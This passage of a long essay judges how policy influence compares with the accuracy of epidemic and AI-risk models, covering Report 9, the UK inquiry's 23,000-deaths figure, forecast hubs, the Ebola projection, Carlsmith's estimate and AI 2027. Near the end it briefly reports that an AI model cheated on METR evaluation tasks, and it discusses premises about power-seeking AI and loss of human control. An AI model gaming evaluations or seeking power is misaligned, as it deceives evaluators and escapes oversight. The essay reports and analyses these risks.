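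But the evidence that the change was already under way is stronger. Johnson and his advisers had agreed to it in principle before Report 9 became public, and the report's central message was not new. Riley had proposed the same change of strategy a week earlier. He told the inquiry that scientists' understanding of how much demand an uncontrolled epidemic would put on hospitals had not changed between mid-February and 9 March. He also rejected Report 9's statement that its conclusion "has only been reached in the last few days", although he co-authored the report.

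Ferguson answered that the estimate of intensive-care demand had roughly doubled because of evidence from Italy, and that the health service had only just supplied its capacity figures. He accepted that the conclusion would have been the same without the new estimate. Report 9's figures support this, since even half the demand it projected under its best mitigation package would have far exceeded capacity.

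Other evidence reached Downing Street at the same time. At the inquiry, counsel showed Riley a photograph of a whiteboard that Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, and others had used in those meetings. Riley thought some of its curves resembled his own, but added that many people inside and outside government were making the same points that week. John Edmunds, a SAGE member from the London School, said Italy's lockdown had opened the "policy space" for a British one. British media coverage of Italian hospitals may also have persuaded ministers more than any simulation did. Nickson and colleagues found that by the beginning of March, the wish to avoid similar scenes in Britain was driving the main decisions.

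Report 9 did not model the stay-at-home order of 23 March either. Ferguson testified that its scenarios were much closer to the measures of 16 and 18 March, which were mostly voluntary apart from the school closures. Ministers went further because the epidemic was growing faster than expected and London's intensive-care units were about to fill. Vallance told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that without good compliance, the country had not looked on track to keep demand below capacity. By the time of the order, officials were reacting more to hospital data than to projections.

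Report 9 therefore did not cause the lockdown, though the calculations behind it probably helped to turn a growing worry into a decision between 12 and 16 March. They could do so because ministers already aimed to keep the health service from being overwhelmed. Intensive-care capacity set a fixed limit for that aim, whereas a projected death toll has no obvious level at which a government must act, and ministers had known for weeks of a projection of half a million deaths. As late as 12 March, Vallance showed the public a slide on which the epidemic did not exceed capacity. Once officials had a reliable figure for capacity and plotted the projections against it, the existing strategy was indefensible.

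Political demand also affected which policy models existed when the window opened. Edmunds said SAGE's modelers had not simulated a lockdown until mid-March because "it didn't seem to be on the agenda". Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that ministers had asked SAGE for measures that would not lock the country down for a year or more. In February, according to Riley, officials asked SPI-M-O about school closures and delaying the peak, but never whether suppression could work. So the most relevant analysis arrived when ministers wanted it partly because few people had felt free to produce it sooner. Ferguson told the inquiry that SAGE's role was to answer the questions put to it, and agreed that this had made its members less ready to raise issues themselves.

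Johnson's government did not want a lockdown, which is hard to reconcile with a purely cynical version of the timing account, in which ministers pick a model that supports what they already want. The government needed support for reversing its policy, and scientists who had endorsed the old strategy were well placed to provide it. Ministers said throughout that they were "following the science", a phrase Ferguson rejected at the inquiry because science cannot determine a government's objectives. Birch argues that when advisers recommend a single option, ministers can explain their decision only by saying they trusted the advice, and nobody answers to voters for the value judgments involved. Birch still thinks advisers were right to make a firm recommendation in mid-March, because a neutral list of options might not have led to action in time.

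The timing account can be true even when the modeling is good. Imperial's answer to the main question, whether mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, was sound, and Riley, the London School and the news from Italy all supported it. But the timing account suggests that a weaker analysis with the same conclusion, delivered in the same week, might have been just as influential.

### The effect claimed in Washington

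The White House issued its first national distancing guidelines on 16 March, the day Imperial published Report 9, and the report's estimate of 2.2 million American deaths became part of the public case for them. On 29 March, President Trump extended the guidelines to the end of April, citing the 2.2 million deaths that might have occurred if the government had done nothing. A no-action scenario is useful for justifying a policy because almost any later death toll will look like a success by comparison.

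IHME's supporters and critics both credit its charts with changing policy, but Birx showed them at the White House two days after Trump announced the extension. Judging by the dates, the charts justified that decision rather than prompted it. The task force could have seen the projections earlier, since IHME had published them days before, but Birx says it reached the same numbers independently.

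The claims about Washington are harder to check than the British ones. In Britain, an inquiry with legal powers obtained advisers' emails, often timestamped, and SAGE's minutes are public. The American accounts come mostly from participants and other interested parties.

### The inquiry's 23,000 deaths

Five years later, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry used another Imperial calculation to judge the decision itself. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a press release of 20 November, reported the finding of the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, that the four UK governments had done "too little, too late". Hallett concluded that a mandatory lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to the inquiry, this would have meant approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England alone in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. The executive summary of the full report gave the reduction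 as 48%, which implies that the first wave caused about 48,000 deaths and that about 25,000 of them would still have happened.

The inquiry's secretary explained the source of the number in a letter three months later. It came from an academic paper by Knock and colleagues, on which Ferguson had based his evidence (Connah, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Ferguson had argued since June 2020 that locking down a week earlier could have halved the death toll. To make such an estimate, modelers start with a transmission model that reproduces the actual epidemic, change the dates of the government's measures, run the model again and compare the deaths.

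The result depends on which interventions are moved earlier. Ferguson told the inquiry that his team had moved "all interventions back a week", including the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the compulsory lockdown. But the executive summary attributed the whole reduction to imposing "a mandatory lockdown" on or immediately after 16 March. In Ferguson's scenario, people would already have spent the week before lockdown following official advice to avoid contact. The 23,000 figure is an estimate of the benefit of introducing all the measures a week earlier, and it does not show how much of that benefit would have come from compulsion.

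The calculation also assumes that people would have responded to the same measures much the same way a week earlier. The UK had reported 3,611 cases by 16 March and 12,468 by 23 March, so the public might have been less frightened and less careful at the earlier date. Ferguson said his models were not meant to predict how people would react on their own initiative, and that nobody had a validated method for doing so.

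The total covers deaths only up to 1 July. A smaller first wave would have left more people susceptible in the autumn, as SAGE had feared, but probably not enough to change the result much. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, 23,000 fewer deaths means about 2.6 million fewer infections, or under 5% of England's population. According to Ferguson, the second wave killed about twice as many people as the first. Its size would have depended far more on what the government did next than on the extra susceptible people.

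A rough calculation suggests that 48% is not an exaggeration. If the government had taken every step a week earlier, the epidemic would have begun to slow at the size it had reached seven days before. If infections doubled every four days, a rate Ferguson used in his testimony, they would grow by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in a week. At that rate, acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by about 70%. A cut of 48% corresponds to a doubling time of just over seven days, longer than any SAGE estimated that month. The calculation ignores any voluntary caution that would have slowed the virus anyway, but it supports the inquiry's general conclusion that a week's delay cost many lives.

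Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two professors who have often criticized Covid-19 modeling, argued that the inquiry had presented speculative modeling as settled historical fact, according to Johnston's (2026) GB News report, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation made a similar complaint in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter to the inquiry dated 19 February 2026. The regulator objected to the statement in the executive summary that "modelling has established" the reduction in deaths. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the calculation allowed for voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown.

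Connah replied the same day and conceded that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the regulator had not questioned the inquiry's conclusions, and that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made the role of voluntary restrictions clear. He wrote that the verdict on timing rested on all the written and oral evidence, and that leaving out the uncertainty in one model therefore did not change it.

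Heneghan and Jefferson were right about the wording, because no one can observe the epidemic that would have followed an earlier lockdown. Their criticism does much less to weaken the finding that earlier action would have saved lives, which follows from how fast infections were growing. It is stronger against the claim that the earlier action needed to be compulsory. The inquiry found that if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Ferguson testified that the UK will never know whether the measures of 16 and 18 March would have been enough on their own.

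The claim became more certain each time someone shortened it.

| Where the claim appeared | Wording |
|---|---|
| Main body of the inquiry's report | Locking down earlier "could have" reduced deaths by an "estimated" 23,000 |
| Executive summary | "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" |
| Press release | "modelling shows" that there "would have been" fewer deaths |
| BBC News | The delay "led to 23,000 more deaths in England" |

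The main report sets out the limits of such modeling, but it runs to 800 pages and few people will read that far. Most will have seen the number in a summary or headline. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* attributed the figure to the inquiry and did not mention a model in that passage. A reader would reasonably have taken it for a count of people who died because of the delay.

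The inquiry had used the figure to support a conclusion it had reached on other grounds. According to Connah, Hallett found the model's output useful for "illustrating a broader finding". Most witnesses agreed that the lockdown had come a week too late, and the Imperial calculation added an estimate of the deaths due to the delay. By the time the inquiry corrected its wording, the figure had circulated for three months. Connah promised stronger checks on statistics in the summaries of its eight remaining reports.

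## The case that rough models deserve their influence

Ministers may adopt a policy model because it is available when they need it, and still be right to use it. The argument for rough models is that a government that has to decide within days should rely on the best estimate it has, even a rough one, because the alternative is someone's guess.

### Written and unwritten models

Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, argued that everyone who predicts how an epidemic or a war will unfold is using a model. Usually the model is only in their head, where nobody can see its assumptions or test whether they are consistent. When people ask a modeler, "Can you validate your model?", Epstein, who simulates epidemics and societies, suggested replying, "Can you validate yours?" Once somebody writes a model down, others can replicate its results, compare them with data and change the assumptions to see which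 ones matter.

Formal and informal models both influenced the British decisions of March 2020. Researchers later ran CovidSim thousands of times and learned which assumptions about behavior most affected its projected death tolls. Nobody could test the opposing worry, that a long period of distancing would do more harm than the virus, in the same way. Riley had asked for a written analysis of that worry and never found one.

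Epstein's argument depends on someone inspecting the model in time. Imperial released its rebuilt code only after the lockdown had begun, and the full sensitivity analysis came even later. In mid-March, ministers had Report 9's stated assumptions but could not draw on anyone's tests of them.

Epstein also claimed less for models than their users often do. He said that they cannot replace judgment, and he listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build them, including finding out which uncertainties matter most. The UK government gives an example from early 2021, when ministers were planning the end of lockdown. Modelers found that vaccination alone would almost certainly not stop the virus from spreading, so a large wave was likely once restrictions ended. Its size depended on how well the vaccines worked and how people behaved, which nobody could know in advance, so the modelers recommended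 easing restrictions according to the data rather than on fixed dates. The government reports that events confirmed these findings, though it is judging its own advisers. The recommendation needed only a rough idea of the numbers.

### When to act on a doubtful alarm

A simple decision rule shows why a rough estimate can be enough. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, L the loss if it is right and the government does nothing, and A the cost of acting. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting costs A whether or not the alarm is right, assuming that it prevents the whole loss. The government should therefore act if

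p × L > A, or equivalently p > A / L

Suppose acting on an alarm costs A, and ignoring an alarm that proves right causes a loss L. If L is ten times A, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability p that the alarm is right is above 0.1. If a government faces 100 alarms, each with a 20% chance of being right, acting on all of them costs 100A. Ignoring them all leads to an expected loss of 20L, or 200A, twice the cost of acting, even though about 80 of the alarms are false.

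Under this rule, people who disagree about a policy model can still agree about what to do. If critics put p at 0.3 and defenders put it at 0.9, both should want to act, and further work on the estimate would not change the decision. But the threshold rises if action is less effective, so if acting prevents only half the loss, p has to be above 0.2.

The same method can compare acting now with waiting. Suppose a week's wait would settle whether the alarm is right, but would cause unavoidable extra harm D if the alarm is right. Acting now costs A. Waiting costs p × (A + D) on average, where p is the probability that the alarm is right, because late action and the extra harm occur only in that case. With p at 0.3, waiting is cheaper as long as D is less than about 2.3 times A. That may well hold for a slow-moving hazard, but in an epidemic that doubles every three or four days, D can quickly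 exceed that limit.

### Alarming numbers and credibility

The obvious objection is that the most frightening estimate would decide policy, however weak it was. If L is a thousand times A, the government should act on a chance of one in a thousand, and if L is a million times A, on a chance of one in a million. Nobody can tell such probabilities apart by examining a policy model. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined stranger who gets people to hand over money by promising ever larger rewards. The rule can also support opposite policies. An opponent of lockdowns could claim a tiny chance that they would cause a social collapse, and the same arithmetic would then rule them out.

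One answer is to lower the probability p as the claimed loss L grows. If a claimed loss of 10 × A deserves a probability of 0.1, a claimed loss of 100 × A with no better evidence should get 0.01 or less. Then p × L never rises above A, so modelers gain nothing by exaggerating and have to produce evidence instead, which could include independent estimates that agree, measurements of the main inputs, or a record of accurate forecasts by the same method.

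Too strict a limit on forecasts would lead governments to ignore disasters that have no precedent. In early 2020, a forecast of half a million British deaths was far outside recent experience, but it followed from two inputs that officials could compare with data from abroad. That evidence, rather than the size of the figure, justified taking the forecast seriously. A limit is harder to set for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past forecasts and nobody has measured the inputs as directly.

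### The record of pooled forecasts

Short-term epidemic forecasts have a long record. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts each week from universities, companies and individuals. From June it combined them into one ensemble forecast, first by averaging them and later by taking the median.

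*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The 28 included the ensemble and a naive baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay at the latest week's level, with a range based on past weekly changes.

Each forecast consisted of a median and 11 ranges of different widths. The score for one range was

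score = width of the range + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome missed it

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. Suppose a 50% range for deaths ran from 40 to 60, and 30 people died. The width is 20, and the miss of 10 costs 4 × 10 = 40, so the score is 60. Missing a 95% range by the same distance would cost 40 × 10 = 400, because a forecaster who claims to be nearly certain should rarely be wrong. Cramer and colleagues combined the scores for all the ranges with the error of the median, so that lower totals were better. Forecasters do best on average under this system by stating their real uncertainty.

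| Forecast | Error relative to the baseline | Coverage of 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes, the best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 0.74 | 80% |
| IHME's transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and beat it in every state. It ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. That consistency is valuable to officials, who cannot know which model will do best next week.

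The results also show that prestige did not guarantee accuracy. IHME's model had about a fifth less error than the baseline, but its 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths only 59% of the time, so it was still overconfident after IHME replaced its original curve. Dean Karlen, a physicist, and Steve McConnell, who runs a software training company, both did better.

Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they reached, with about 76% more error at four weeks than at one. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error by then was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error, mainly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise. Even the ensemble tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling.

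Case forecasts were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million of them. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. While cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the actual counts fell within the 95% ranges. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow reported cases by a few weeks, but for the same reason death forecasts give officials less warning. An official who knew this record would give a confident case forecast much less weight during a surge, which is the kind of limit on p that the decision rule needs.

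Since then, researchers have mostly confirmed that pooling helps, but also that it has limits. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of models from the European version of the Hub. Larger ensembles were more accurate and more consistent, with most of the gain achieved by four models. Choosing the models that had done best in recent weeks gave no clear advantage. But pooling cannot help much when every team misses the same change. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, the Australian ensemble performed worst in the first Omicron wave, the only period in which all four teams contributed.

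AI systems can now write competitive forecasting software. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a Google system to generate and select programs that forecast Covid-19 hospital admissions. Their average score for the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble, which is about 10% less error. They ran the comparison afterward, using data available on 1 May 2025, so the programs may have benefited from data corrections that the teams forecasting live did not have.

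The Hub's evidence cannot justify the influence that the two models had in March 2020, because its evaluation began after those policy decisions and most of the forecasts reached only four weeks ahead. But it supports giving officials a pooled short-term forecast with a range that reflects its uncertainty, which neither government had when it first imposed restrictions.

### The Ebola estimate of 2014

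Long-range scenarios are harder to defend on their record, as a CDC estimate shows. In September 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues multiplied this by 2.5 to correct for suspected underreporting, which gave 1.4 million. They based the factor on expert opinion about how many hospital beds Ebola patients were using.

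The projection assumed no additional interventions and no change in behavior, such as how people buried the dead. Meltzer and colleagues expected about 6,000 reported cases in Liberia and 2,000 in Sierra Leone by 30 September, with cases doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. At the midpoints of those ranges, growth over the remaining 112 days gives about 507,000 cases in Liberia and 18,000 in Sierra Leone, close to the published total. But for Liberia, a doubling time of 20 days gives only about 290,000 cases, while 15 days gives over a million. The January figure was therefore very sensitive to a growth rate that nobody knew precisely and that was unlikely to stay constant.

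Meltzer and colleagues were open about much of this. Their estimates were within 9% of reported cases 11 to 16 days after their data ended, but they warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months. The January projection went nearly five months past the data. They left it out of their abstract and wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as aid arrived. But the CDC included both the 550,000 and the 1.4 million in the summary at the top of its *Questions and Answers* (2014).

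By 25 January 2015, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea together had reported 22,092 cases and 8,810 deaths, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015), a CDC update. These reported cases are fairly compared with the uncorrected projection of 550,000, which was at least 25 times too high.

The CDC explained the gap in a second *Questions and Answers* (2015). It said its September figures had described what could happen if nobody acted, and that new treatment units, home care kits, community education and significant changes in behavior had followed. That explanation is reasonable for Sierra Leone, where weekly cases peaked in mid-November. But in Liberia, which accounted for almost all of the projected cases, weekly cases peaked between 14 and 20 September, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014). The CDC published its estimate on 26 September, so neither the estimate nor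 any aid it prompted can have caused that peak.

A scenario that assumed behavior would stay the same was probably already out of date for Liberia when it appeared. Other researchers tried to avoid this problem in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, where their model allowed the rates of hospitalization and safe burial to change over time.

A government did not need to believe the January figure of 1.4 million cases to conclude that a month's delay would lead to many more cases. In a simulation that also assumed fast growth, Meltzer and colleagues modeled a plan to get 70% of patients into treatment units within 90 days. If the plan started on 23 September, daily cases peaked at 1,335. Starting 30 days later raised the peak to 4,178, and starting 60 days later led to 10,184 daily cases by the end of the simulation.

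The decision rule also supports acting on heavily discounted figures. A 4% chance of 550,000 cases gives 22,000 expected cases, about as many as the region reported. But a 0.4% chance of 5.5 million also gives 22,000, so this arithmetic cannot show that the projection was any good.

It is unclear how much the estimate influenced governments. The United States had announced its commitments before publication, though officials may have seen the figures earlier. If the estimate did speed up the aid to Sierra Leone, it did some good, but that would not make it sound. Planners who took it literally would have prepared beds for patients who never came, and officials who remember a figure 25 times too high may be slower to respond to the next estimate.

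### Forecasts that change the outcome

Defenders can reply that an alarming projection is supposed to turn out wrong, because people act to prevent the outcome. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argued that Report 9 may have changed what scientists advised, what ministers did and how cautious people were in their daily lives. The effect on the public's caution is the hardest to establish, because people were also reacting to the news and to rising case numbers.

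They compare the modeler to a doctor who warns a patient that smoking and lack of exercise will probably lead to a heart attack within ten years. If the patient changes habits and stays healthy, nobody thinks the doctor incompetent. They conclude that it is fair to count a model's good effects when judging it afterward. But modelers should not exaggerate a projection to get those effects, a practice van Basshuysen and colleagues call "wishful modelling". The CDC's estimate meets this standard because Meltzer and colleagues stated their assumptions and limits, though an honest projection can still be a poor guide.

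Such effects make forecasts hard to score. Suppose that 1,000 people will go to hospital next month if nobody publishes a forecast, and that people frightened by a published forecast prevent one admission for every two it predicts. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to only 500 admissions, while a forecast of 667 prevents 333 and so turns out to be correct. Social scientists have studied how to allow for such reactions since the 1950s, but in an epidemic nobody knows how strongly people will react, and the reaction weakens as they tire of restrictions.

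Projections that influence policy can still be scored in some cases. If modelers publish scenarios for several policies, critics can compare events with the scenario closest to what the government did, though people's voluntary caution may still blur the comparison. If a projection leads ministers to choose a different policy, that only changes which scenario critics should check. Forecasts also have little effect on outcomes over short periods. Most Covid-19 deaths come more than two weeks after infection, so a forecast could do little to change deaths in the next two weeks, and the Covid-19 Forecast Hub could score it fairly.

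Finally, critics can check a scenario's inputs even if its conditions never occurred. For example, people's reactions to a forecast affect the infection fatality rate much less than they affect the number of infections.

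## AI risk estimates in policy

Analysts have estimated AI risk by multiplying probabilities, surveying researchers, running forecasting tournaments and simulating how fast AI will improve. The inputs to a probability of AI catastrophe are mostly opinions, so critics cannot check them the way they can check an epidemic's fatality rate.

### Multiplying six probabilities

The best-known calculation is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who circulated it in 2021 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

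| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
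| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's original estimate is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Raising each of the first five figures by a tenth, so that 65% becomes 71.5%, gives about 8%, and lowering each by a tenth gives about 3%. No evidence could show whether 65% or 71.5% is the better figure. The errors would probably compound, because someone who is too pessimistic about one premise is likely to be too pessimistic about the others. If the five errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the result would typically be off by about a quarter. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

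Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, which gives 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. But a candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the later ones are better than 50%. Carlsmith's estimates allow for this in principle, because each assumes that the earlier premises have come true, but in practice it is hard to know how much seeing them come true would change one's mind.

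The chain makes it easy to see where people disagree. A reader who gives the third premise a 10% chance rather than 40% can change that one figure and get an overall estimate of 1.3%.

### Surveys and wording

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, even though the second question covers only one of the ways the outcome in the first could happen.

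The wording of the question changed the dates even more. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the survey's median date was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when all occupations could be fully automated. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether researchers gave the probability for a certain year or the year for a certain probability.

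The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect among the public. As titotal reports, the Institute's survey of 912 college graduates produced a median estimate of a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the Institute gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. People without a firm opinion seem to take their sense of scale from the question, since percentages suggest a figure of at least 1% and lottery-style odds suggest a tiny one.

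### The forecasting tournament

The Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more careful. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report the forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

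| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to general differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in either group but would prefer the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have tended to beat subject experts. The same tournament's short-term questions give reason to doubt that preference. The Institute reported in 2025 that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened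 that July. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

This is a good reason not to assume that the lower extinction estimate is the more expert one. It is not evidence for the 3% estimate, because being right about mathematics contests doesn't make someone right about whether powerful AI systems would turn on people.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

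Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have better data behind them. Most draw on the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long human experts take to finish each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to the results for each AI model. In simplified form,

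chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time. If H is two hours and b is 1, the AI model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

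METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double seems robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that error alone could make a forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon wrong by about five months.

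The problems are larger at the top of the scale. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, a gap of about four and a half doublings. METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but warned that measurement was getting harder.

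A longer horizon on these tasks also may not mean the same thing for other tasks. METR (2026) pointed out that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's November tests, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

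### *AI 2027* and its curve

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent soon afterward. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. The group said it aimed for predictive accuracy and published technical supplements, including a simulation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder".

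The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the AI Futures Project's most likely single year for the milestones, the group explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Its members' medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of the milestones arriving, were later. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work, was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. A forecast with a long tail of later dates often has a median after its most likely year, but newspapers confused the two. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a specific hypothesis is valuable even when it is unlikely.

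The simulation began with METR's 80% horizon, about 15 minutes in early 2025, and projected it forward to a level at which AI could replace a human coder. The two main forecasters set that level differently, Lifland at ten-year tasks and Nikola Jurkovic at six-week tasks. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that difference alone shifts the forecast by more than two years.

Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In titotal, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger, a computational physicist, worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

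4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total time for n doublings stays below 45 months however large n is, so the superexponential horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. After 36 months, it has doubled about 15 times, from 15 minutes to nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. With a constant doubling time, it would have reached 64 hours.

The date when the projected horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, which the simulation treated as certain. AI's current ability therefore hardly affects the date. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

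The group gave some reasons to expect doublings to get easier, for example that a person who can do a one-month project can probably do a two-month one. titotal thought these reasons weak and showed that the data could not settle the question, because two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

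Some of titotal's other complaints concern polish in the strict sense:

- The graph that accompanied the story, and which the group shared online as evidence that new AI models were on trend, did not come from the simulation. Lifland confirmed that it was meant only to give a rough idea.
- The group described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skill, but the simulation did not use the fit. Each forecaster typed in a date instead.
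- The equation for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated 3% to 30%.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* also responded to titotal but accepted the criticism of the curve.

### The reply and the later dates

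Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes and corrected several of them. They agreed that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and Lifland put the chance at over 10% even without the disputed curve. They also thought their forecast was still the best available and invited critics to produce a better one. Their argument is close to Epstein's defense of explicit models, and titotal could find the errors only because the group had published its code.

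In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a rebuilt simulation. With Lifland's median inputs, the old one had projected a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new one projected December 2031. The group attributed about two years of the five-year gap from January 2027 to an error in the old model, which had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, partly because of a bug. The old model had also assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find. Lifland and Kokotajlo had written that correcting the model moved their dates more than anything that had happened in AI since April, so uncertainty about the original model's structure amounted to several years.

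Events then moved the dates back again.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount |
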